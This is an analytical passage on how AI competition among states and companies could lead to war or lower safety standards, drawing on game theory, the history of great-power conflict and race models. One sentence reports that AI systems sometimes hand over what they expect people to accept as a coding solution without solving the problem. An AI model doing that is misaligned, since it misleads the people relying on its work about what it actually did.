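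The memory loss, α, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about 35 per cent as much as a new one, and at α = 0.01 it counts about 90 per cent as much. The player then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the player ignores the scores and picks every action equally often, and at a very high β almost always picks the action with the highest score.

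When α and β are both small, only their ratio α/β affects where the players end up. An action that always earns 1 builds up a score of 1/α, because at that level the forgetting cancels the new payoff. The probability rule multiplies this score by β, which gives β/α. If one of two actions always earns 1 more than the other, a player with α/β = 2 chooses it 62 per cent of the time, while a player with α/β = 0.2 does so more than 99 per cent of the time. So the lower the ratio, the more strongly a player reacts to what it has learned.

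The competition parameter, Γ, measures how much the players' interests conflict. With *p* players, it is −1 when the payoffs always add up to zero, 0 when the payoffs are independent, and *p* − 1 when all players always receive the same payoff. The correlation between any two players' payoffs is Γ/(*p* − 1). This correlation can be as low as −1 with two players but only −0.5 with three, because three players' payoffs cannot all be perfect opposites of one another.

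At a high α/β, the players settled into the same stable pattern of choices wherever they started. At a low α/β, players with opposed interests usually ended up in chaos, while players with shared interests reached one of several stable patterns, depending on where they started. Near Γ = 0, the players often cycled through the same choices. In some chaotic three-player games, the probability of a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰, so an action could seem abandoned for a long time and then return to regular use.

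Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small games, since ten players with ten actions each would need a hundred billion random payoffs. For larger games they borrowed methods from the physics of disordered materials and calculated where settling stops when each player has a very large number of actions. At Γ = 0 the boundary is

α/β = √(e(*p* − 1)), where e is about 2.718.

| Players (*p*) | Players settle only if α/β is above |
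|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 |

At α/β = 2, for example, play settles with two players but not with three. Roughly, each player receives disturbances from *p* − 1 others, and random disturbances add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so each extra player matters less than the one before. Going from two players to three raises the boundary by 41 per cent, but going from nine to ten raises it by only 6 per cent.

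The difference between two players and three is sharpest in games of pure conflict, where the payoffs add up to zero. In these games, two players settle as long as they forget at all, while three or more stay chaotic over a range of α/β. Rivals with highly capable AI are only partly in conflict, because each wants to be ahead but none wants a catastrophe. Their behaviour could resemble the chaotic games or the games with several stable outcomes, depending on which interest is stronger.

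The chaotic games also had long periods in which the payoffs hardly changed before becoming highly variable again. If relations among AI powers worked like this, a calm decade would be poor evidence that those relations had become stable.

### How much of this carries over

Real interests are not random, which makes real behaviour easier to predict than behaviour in a random game. Almost every government would lose from a nuclear war, whoever started it, and leaders know this without having to learn it by trial and error. This knowledge rules out many combinations of actions. But real payoffs also change, which makes behaviour harder to predict. A new AI model can make a cyberattack easy that was impossible the year before, so even parties that had settled into stable behaviour would have to start learning again.

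The players in the model cannot talk to each other, but governments have embassies, hotlines and treaties. Talking should help most when several outcomes are stable and everyone would rather agree on one than fail to coordinate, as with the two friends and their coffee shops. It helps less when interests are opposed, because a party may gain by misleading the others about its plans and abilities.

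The players also judge actions by how well they would have worked in the past, without considering how the others will respond to their next move. A government that does consider this may avoid an action that worked well last time, but it must forecast the others' behaviour, which is hard if that behaviour is chaotic. Calculating the equilibrium instead may be no easier. Sanders and colleagues note that the best methods known for finding even one equilibrium take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Better AI would let each party calculate more, but it might also give every party more actions to consider.

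Time scale is another problem. The simulations ran for up to 500,000 rounds, while the leaders in an international crisis may make only a dozen important decisions. The model seems better suited to contests with many small moves, such as rivals probing each other's networks every day. It may also suit AI agents that act thousands of times a day, though experiments with such agents are more direct evidence. The number of options matters too. In simulated games with five players and only four actions each, the players settled in some conditions where the theory predicted that they would not.

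The learning rule matches fairly well how people learn to play simple games, and the main result doesn't seem to depend on it. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic multiplayer games* studies six well-known learning rules and concludes that they fail to settle because of cycles of best replies. For example, a defender guards whichever of two networks the attacker last attacked, while the attacker always switches to the unguarded one. These cycles became more dominant as the games got more complicated and more competitive.

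It is therefore unsafe to assume that several rivals will settle into an equilibrium just because one exists. Estimating the probability that they won't would require a value of α/β for a government or an AI company, and it is unclear how anyone would measure that ratio.

### Waltz against Deutsch and Singer

In 1964 Deutsch and Singer gave two reasons for expecting more great powers to mean more peace. As the number of powers grows, an opponent on one issue is more often an ally on another, so fewer pairs become implacable enemies. Each power must also divide its attention among more rivals, which makes it harder for any two to get into a Richardson arms race. If it divides its attention equally, each of two rivals gets 50 per cent, and each of seven gets about 14 per cent. This assumption of equal division reduces each reaction to *k*/(N − 1).

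Waltz, writing in the same year, thought divided attention would lead to miscalculation. He also thought two dominant powers could restrain their own allies. In 1956, for example, the United States made Britain and France give up the Suez Canal after they seized it.

Wayman thinks Waltz's case for bipolarity and Deutsch and Singer's case for multipolarity are partly about different things. He separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. In the Second World War, power in Europe was spread among several states, but nearly all of them belonged to one of two camps. By the early 1970s, two superpowers held most of the power, but the camps had loosened. Waltz's argument is mostly about power, and Deutsch and Singer's is mostly about alliances. If both are right, the safest arrangement is two dominant powers and loose alliances.

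Loose alliances give a system more intermediaries. In 1968, for instance, France offered Paris as a neutral place for talks between the United States and North Vietnam, and both accepted. But loose alliances also tempt outsiders to split them. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which won influence among militant Arab states by arming them against Israel. These examples don't settle whether having several rivals to watch calms a government or confuses it, which has to be judged from the record of wars.

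### What the record of wars shows

Wayman measured the major powers' capabilities at roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965. He called power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the total, and multipolar otherwise. Power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars broke out in those years, so wars were, if anything, slightly less frequent under multipolar power. But three-quarters of the wars under multipolar power were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under bipolar power were small.

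The results for alliances were less consistent. In the twentieth century, war decreased as alliances loosened (a correlation of −0.56 between the changes). In the nineteenth century, looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suspects that rising hostility then both broke up alliances and caused wars. He had about thirty data points, and the link between multipolar power and large wars weakens with other cut-off points, so each of these numbers is weak evidence on its own.

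The closest historical test of the counting argument comes from Bueno de Mesquita's *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (1975). He grouped all states, not only the major powers, by their alliances and counted the pairs the groups could form. Wayman reports that in the twentieth century the number of pairs correlated at 0.32 with the amount of war in the next five years, and an increase in pairs correlated at 0.52. Taken at face value, the number of pairs would account for about 10 per cent of the variation in war, and the increase for about 27 per cent.

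Wayman objects that the method gives every group the same weight. In 1960 one of the groups consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Counting that group raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, the same increase as counting NATO. The objection seems right for wars between great powers. It applies equally to any count of AI holders that treats a small group with a downloaded model the same as a superpower.

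Later work cast more doubt on the number of powers as a cause of war. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, found no support for the usual hypotheses about polarity and war in 150 years of data. He assumed that uncertainty comes from changes in the structure of the international system, not from the structure itself. In the twentieth century, the outbreak and length of wars were closely linked to increases in the tightness of alliances. If the same is true of AI, the years when new parties acquire highly capable systems and all the parties realign could be more dangerous than a settled period with the same number of parties.

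Motin makes the strongest historical claim against three-power systems in particular. He studied the eastern Mediterranean from 281 to 202 BC, when Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire were the great powers, and two periods when three states divided China, from 214 to 264 and from 535 to 577. He counted nine central wars in these 174 years, or one every 19 years. A central war is an intense war that involves most of the great powers and could destroy one of them. He took his comparison figures for other systems from two datasets.

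| Great powers | Years per central war, main comparison | Years per central war, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 35 | 31 |
| Three | 19 | – |
| Four or more | 39 | 85 |

In both datasets, systems with four or more powers had fewer central wars than systems with two. If every pair of powers added the same risk, five powers would fight about ten times as often as two. If these figures are informative at all, the danger is greatest with three powers.

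They may not mean much. If central wars broke out at random at a constant rate, nine in 174 years would be compatible with a true average of anything from one every 10 years to one every 42, which includes both 35 and 39. The count also depends on judgement. Motin says the whole Three Kingdoms period in China could be counted as one long war, but he counts three separate ones.

The rulers' ambitions might also explain the wars. All three systems arose from the break-up of an empire, and their rulers wanted to put it back together. The Mediterranean kings wanted to restore the empire of Alexander the Great, and the Chinese rulers wanted to reunify China. Rulers who each claim the whole territory might well fight every twenty years whether there are two, three or six of them. Motin chose cases that differ in geography, culture and military technique so that polarity would be the likely cause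 of anything they had in common, but they also had this ambition in common.

Motin's explanation for the wars does not depend on unpredictability either. Suppose three powers have strengths of 9, 6 and 3, and the winners of a war divide the loser's strength roughly in proportion to their own. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the middle one, it ends up with a strength of about 5 against its rival's 13. If it helps the middle one defeat the strongest, it ends up with 6 against 12. The two weaker powers should therefore side against the strongest, and in Motin's cases they mostly did, though in sixth-century China they did not openly ally. On this account, a world of three powers is dangerous even though it is fairly easy to predict who will side with whom.

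Other scholars have used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion about war. Motin cites Wagner's argument that three roughly equal powers should be peaceful, because if one attacks another, the third has to help the victim or face a much stronger winner alone. Motin replies that two of the three can also combine against the third, which then has no possible ally. Which of these happens probably depends on how quickly a war can be won. If highly capable AI made a sudden victory possible, the third power might have no time to help, and Wagner's argument would be much weaker.

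### When large numbers help

Adding parties can also make some things easier to predict. An insurer has a good idea of how many houses will burn down next year, without knowing which ones. Suppose each holder of a capable AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 holders there would be about 10 accidents a year, and usually between 4 and 16. With 100,000 holders there would be about 1,000, and usually between 940 and 1,060. The uncertainty is a much smaller share of the total with more holders, although nobody can say which of them will cause the accidents.

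Averaging makes the total predictable only if the accidents are largely independent. Suppose all 1,000 holders run the same downloaded model, and it has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average is still 10 accidents a year, but the actual number is always 0 or 1,000. Averaging can also fail to help when holders react to one another. In the three-player games that Sanders and colleagues studied, the players' total payoff still went through calm and turbulent periods, much as prices do on financial markets.

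Averaging is therefore most useful for forecasting common, small harms from many separate users, such as fraud. It helps little in forecasting relations among three to eight major holders, because a single decision by one of them can change the whole outcome.

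## Hidden capabilities, shifting power and miscalculation

The number of rivals does not explain why any two of them would fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so if they can roughly foresee how it would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents such agreements. The usual answer is that no authority above states forbids war. This leaves states free to fight, but it does not explain why they fail to settle.

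### The bargain that war wastes

In Fearon's illustration, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range exists even if one side is much weaker, though the weaker side's share will be small.

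Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or perhaps being the first to build superintelligence. Fearon argues that states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that the problem posed by indivisible prizes is a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. That seems right, since whoever loses the draw might still refuse to hand over the prize.

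Fearon thinks that rational leaders miss the bargain mainly because they hide what they know or because they cannot commit themselves to it.

### Hidden strength

If both states in the $100 example are certain of winning, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split can give both that much. The same is true if each puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent, because each then expects war to be worth $55, and together they would need $110.

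The trouble arises because the two estimates conflict. Uncertainty that both sides share does not cause it. If both think a war would be a coin toss, the result could hardly be less predictable, but any split that leaves each side more than $30 is still better for both than fighting.

States with conflicting estimates could compare what they know, but each has a motive to mislead. A weak state gets better terms if it seems strong, and a strong one may hide a capability so that its rival does not prepare for it. In Fearon's model, talk alone therefore achieves nothing. If A demanded less whenever B said it would fight, B would always say so, and A would learn to ignore it. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined party would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also creates a real risk of war.

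Fearon's main example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they could win, and refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Announcing its strength would not have worked, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining its war plans would have reduced its chances of winning.

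Some AI capabilities have the same drawback to a greater degree. A state whose AI had found a way to black out a rival's cities could prove it by naming the flaw in the grid, but the rival would then fix the flaw.

### A promise that a rising power cannot keep

The commitment problem can cause war even when nobody hides anything. Suppose A and B dispute a prize that yields 1 in each of ten periods. War would cost each side 0.5 once and permanently settle who owns the prize. A would win now with probability 0.8, so war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 7.5 to A and 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 to B. Splitting each period's yield 80–20 would give 8 to A and 2 to B, which is better for both than war.

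Now suppose both know that A's chance will fall to 0.5 next period and stay there. From then on, B could get 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 4 of the 9 that remain. The most A can get from peace is the whole yield now and 5 later, or 6 in total. A therefore attacks. B would willingly promise today to keep to the 80–20 split, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

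If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.75, B could get just 1.75 by fighting later, so A can get up to 8.25 from peace. Whether A gets that much depends on how hard B bargains.

| A's chance from next period | War now is worth | Most that peace can give A | What A gets if B dictates later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

In Fearon's own model, the rising side dictates the terms, so A would attack in both cases. With these numbers, A always attacks if its chance will drop below about 0.67 and has no reason to attack if its chance will stay above about 0.78. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether A expects B to show restraint.

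The speed of the change also matters, because a loss of strength that rules out peace when it is sudden can leave room for peace when it is gradual. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a period, reaching 0.5 only in the seventh. B would then do best to fight in the fourth period, when war would be worth 1.95 to it. If B settles for that much over the ten periods, A can keep 8.05, which is more than it could get by attacking now.

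A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect B ever to attack. This motive seems to be common. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning the $100, each side can expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both sides that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. Leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet did not think this made war inevitable. He finds it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer acceptable bargains, which makes bluffing and misjudgement more likely to lead to war.

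### When defence looks like attack

The security dilemma, in which one state's defences frighten another, gets worse when outsiders cannot tell what a new capability is for. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the standard account in 1978. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, applies this account to AI. Sarah Kreps summarises Jervis as arguing that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and that one of them may come to believe it will face a stronger enemy if it waits.

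AI makes the distinction hard to draw. A system that finds flaws in its owner's software for engineers to fix can also find the same flaws in a rival's. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe point out that algorithms for managing supply chains can also coordinate swarms of armed drones.

Fearon's 1995 article raises an objection to explaining wars by the security dilemma. If a state foresaw that its build-up would provoke an attack, it is unclear why it went ahead. If it did not foresee this, it is unclear why its rival failed to warn it. The security dilemma may well explain arms races, but it can explain a war only in combination with hidden information or an inability to make binding promises, and AI could create both.

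### What outsiders can see

AI is harder to count than missiles because, as Kreps notes, most of its progress happens inside datasets, private code and computer clusters, where outsiders cannot easily assess it. Companies lead much of the work, and their plans may differ from their governments', so a rival that understood a government's intentions perfectly could still misjudge what that country's companies would do.

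Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more hopeful about hardware. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need a lot of construction and electricity, so governments can estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have. But a company may operate a data centre in another country, which hides who controls it, and the same chips can serve civilian or military work. Better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect, also let one party do more than another with the same hardware.

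Testing the systems fills only part of this gap. A test records what a model did with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it, so a failure does not prove that the model lacks the skill, and someone else may later find a better prompt. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Brundage observes that AI systems sometimes produce what they expect people to accept as a solution to a coding problem without solving it. A rival usually cannot test a model that its owner keeps in-house, so the rival has to rely on the results the owner publishes, and the owner may have reasons to seem stronger or weaker than it is.

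The danger from a hidden advance depends on how big a lead an attacker needs. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled two equal states that can each build one weapon per period. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if its weapons outnumber the defender's by a set ratio. If that ratio is 1.5 to 1, the two states stop at three weapons each, because building a fourth before the other side could respond would give only a 4-to-3 advantage. If either could secretly add four weapons, the same reasoning would require nine each. In a more complex version, states may fight at the outset if building up to a safe level would cost too much. The model fits AI loosely at best, since it assumes that old weapons keep their value, while a two-year-old AI system is usually obsolete. Still, it gives a reason to expect that poor monitoring would make an arms race longer and more expensive.

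Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks about as well as people or better. She concludes that fast development that rivals could observe would be safer than slow development in secret. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival will interpret a move.

AI seems unlikely to forecast decisions about war reliably. Karl Mueller of RAND expects them to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors matter and there are few historical cases to learn from. Each side would also still have a motive to mislead others about itself. Openness would reduce miscalculation, but a sudden shift in power could still lead to war. In the worked example, such a shift left no room for peace even though both sides knew everything. Brundage points out that Cold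 War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual deterrence, but he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

### A signal with two audiences

A party with one rival can tailor its signals to that rival, but with two, a signal that reassures one may alarm the other. Suppose party A has two rivals, B and C. B feels safe only if A has at most 8 units of some cyber capability, while C will leave A alone only if A has at least 9. A can satisfy either rival but not both. A might tell B privately that the extra units are meant for C, but B would have only A's word for it, and the units would work just as well against B.

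The United States has presented its missile defences as protection against small hostile states such as North Korea, but they still alarmed Russia. Fearon writes in his chapter of the 2025 collection that Russian worries about these defences, and about the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, seem to have contributed to projects such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself.

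The crisis of July 1914 had similar problems. When the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might side with France and Russia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that the British and French might commit themselves just to keep Russia's friendship, perhaps without believing that German mobilisation meant war. A promise meant to reassure Russia was therefore weak evidence of how seriously Britain took the threat of war. Bethmann also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon explains that he was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria, because the truth could have turned British opinion against him. Britain did not give its stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

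Other rivals also watch how a dispute ends. If A lets B inspect its data centres after a threat, C may conclude that threats work on A. Fearon notes that a state may fight a destructive war rather than make a concession that would encourage others to challenge it. Having more rivals can therefore make it riskier for A to compromise with any one of them, even if the compromise would do A little harm on its own.

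### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and gives more weight to the commitment problem. A state that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong has little reason to trust promises the rival makes beforehand, so if it is going to act, it has to act early.

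Analysts call an attack preventive if a state would rather fight now than later, and preemptive if it expects to be attacked and wants to strike first. Brundage uses "preemptive" for much of what others would call preventive. A state might believe that its rival was about to develop AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, and feel it had to strike even with incomplete information.

Mueller treats preventive attack as the most relevant route from an AGI race to war. In an earlier RAND paper, he listed four powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI: irresistible military and cyber force, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. Leaders who believed in even one of these might consider an attack, even if they were wrong. They could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, models and researchers, using missiles,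 cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from catching up.

Mueller nevertheless thinks deterrence will usually hold. Leaders who want to attack may still decide that the likely consequences are too bad, and wars between states have been rare over the past eighty years. China's leaders might also prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A preventive attack would disrupt the research they hoped to exploit. Mueller and three RAND colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

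He is less confident about small or secret attacks, because the threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind either, since it would lose less than its rival in an exchange that Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. With several rivals, the victim may also retaliate against the wrong one, as in the invented blackout.

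### Whether AI will shift power that sharply

The argument for preventive attack depends on a large and sudden shift in power. In a 2025 chapter, Fearon doubts that AI will produce one between nuclear states. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To remove that protection from a well-prepared state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody can test in advance. The defender could add decoys and make some choices by coin toss, whose results no AI could predict from the information it would have. Even a perfect missile shield might fail, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities.

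In the worked example, A attacks because war reduces its payoff by only 0.5. If war reduced each side's payoff by 7, attacking now would be worth just 1 to A, which it could get in peace by taking this period's yield. A nuclear war would do far more harm than most prizes are worth. Fearon therefore thinks that neither sudden "wonder weapons" nor a broad shift in world power is likely enough to justify a preemptive attack or an intensive arms race. RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd include both fears in a list of AGI's hard security problems.

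AI advantages may also be slow to turn into military power. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and trained units, and people with conflicting interests have to agree on thousands of details. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at nearly the same time, and they think uncertainty about how long a lead will last discourages drastic action.

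Fearon suggests that hidden capabilities could even make war less likely. A government that suspects a rival has penetrated its military networks cannot be sure that its own attack will work, and if both sides have this doubt, both have a reason not to attack. War could become more likely, however, if only one side has penetrated the other's networks and knows it.

Fearon's reply is persuasive about deliberate attempts to disarm a major nuclear power, but other dangers remain. Steps that states take to protect their deterrents, such as hiding warheads abroad, can themselves be dangerous. Mueller's point about belief also applies, since leaders who wrongly think that a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation may still attack. Fearon also describes a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can prevail. A government in such a crisis has a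 motive to misstate how much risk it will accept.

Most states and all companies lack nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a non-nuclear state. An AI holder without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector could lose much of its bargaining power when a rival's AI improves. It therefore has more reason to fear a sudden shift than the United States or China does.

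## Competition that lowers safety standards

In an AI race, each party gains from being first or ahead, so one that fears a rival's progress may try to work faster rather than attack. It can do this by spending less time testing a model, securing it and fixing faults. If its rivals do the same, they all end up with more dangerous systems and roughly the same ranking as before.

### How a lead buys safety

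*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can compensate for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

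If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

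- It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ.

Accepting defeat is at least as good if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants the most safety it can have without losing first place, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk drops to 40 per cent.

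If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that interval into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the average gap between the best two teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals this gap, and the expected risk is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1). The risk therefore rises with the number of teams, from 67 per cent for two to 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same results.

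The extra risk comes from close competition between the leading projects, so the total number of AI projects is a poor measure of it. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI. Most of them probably had no realistic chance of finishing first, and such projects do not narrow the gap between the top two. Cheaper computation or a downloaded model therefore increases this risk only if it brings a newcomer close to the leaders.

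### When knowing less is safer

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The percentages below follow from the formulas for all three versions. A capability range of 2 means capabilities lie between 0 and 2, so dropping all precautions makes up only half the difference between the strongest and weakest possible teams.

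| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams don't know who is ahead. A team that doesn't know it is behind still has a fair chance of winning, which it would spoil by making its own AI dangerous. Once it knows it is behind, it has much less to lose. At an enmity of 1, defeat is worth nothing to it, so it drops every precaution, and the leader can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows.

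In the last row, though, full information is safer than private information. Suppose a team has a capability of 0.3 and its only rival has 0.05. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the rival might be almost as capable. If it also knows the rival's capability, it chooses 0.5.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that companies test their models constantly and outsiders rank them. Companies can keep their results private or share them, and in the model either can be safer. Sharing may also have a benefit that the table leaves out, because secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and more trust means less enmity. For two fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. Kreps argued for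 AI development that rivals can observe as a way to avoid war, but if such openness did not build trust, it could still lead close competitors to cut corners.

Adding teams can lower the risk, but only if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows its own capability and no other team's. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 5, going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If every team knew the others' capabilities too, the same change would raise the risk from about 10 to 22 per cent.

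The model's biggest simplification is probably that a precaution always slows a team down. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable, and a company would do that work even in a close race. The race in the model is also a single event with one winner, so a team cannot respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own.

### A race with many rounds

Since 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and various colleagues have published evolutionary models, in which players respond to one another over time and copy strategies that seem to work instead of calculating the best one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) combines a model of this kind with an experiment on people. It also cites other models of how uncertainty and information can encourage risky deployment, including Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's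 (2024) model of international technology races.

In the experiment, two participants played companies developing a technology. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself, whatever the other player did:

| Player's choice | Payment if rival chooses Safe | Payment if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
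| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

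For a race of exactly nine rounds, these rules give a player the following expected earnings:

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Safe in the first round only, rival never does | 17 | 17 | 17 |

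One Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize from a player who never makes one, and the risk is worth taking even in the 90 per cent treatment. Oddly, the last row shows that when the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player earns more by falling half a step behind than by keeping level. An AI disaster of the kind in Armstrong's model would harm the loser too.

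In the evolutionary model, players use one of four strategies. They always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the rival's last choice. A player with strategy B switches to strategy A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(*f*A − *f*B))), where *f*A and *f*B are the two strategies' average earnings and β is how strongly players respond to the difference. At a high β, always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. Starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 per cent, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90 per cent. So precautions can survive a long race when dropping them is risky enough and each player takes precautions if its rival did. This cannot happen in Armstrong's model, where the race is a single event and players have no earlier choices to copy.

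The model's match with the experiment is only weak evidence for the model. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the model's strategies after seeing how participants behaved, and the best fit had a β of only 0.01. At that value, when a player compares its strategy with one that earns 50 units more, it switches only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by pure chance.

### What the participants did

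Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The rest mostly ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. About 44 per cent of them were South African and 11 per cent Polish.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. They also expected general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

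The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, after seeing the first results. Its participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation). But 67 of the 97 people in that group were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments were no longer statistically significant.

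A rival's last choice was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that began choosing Unsafe early and kept doing so.

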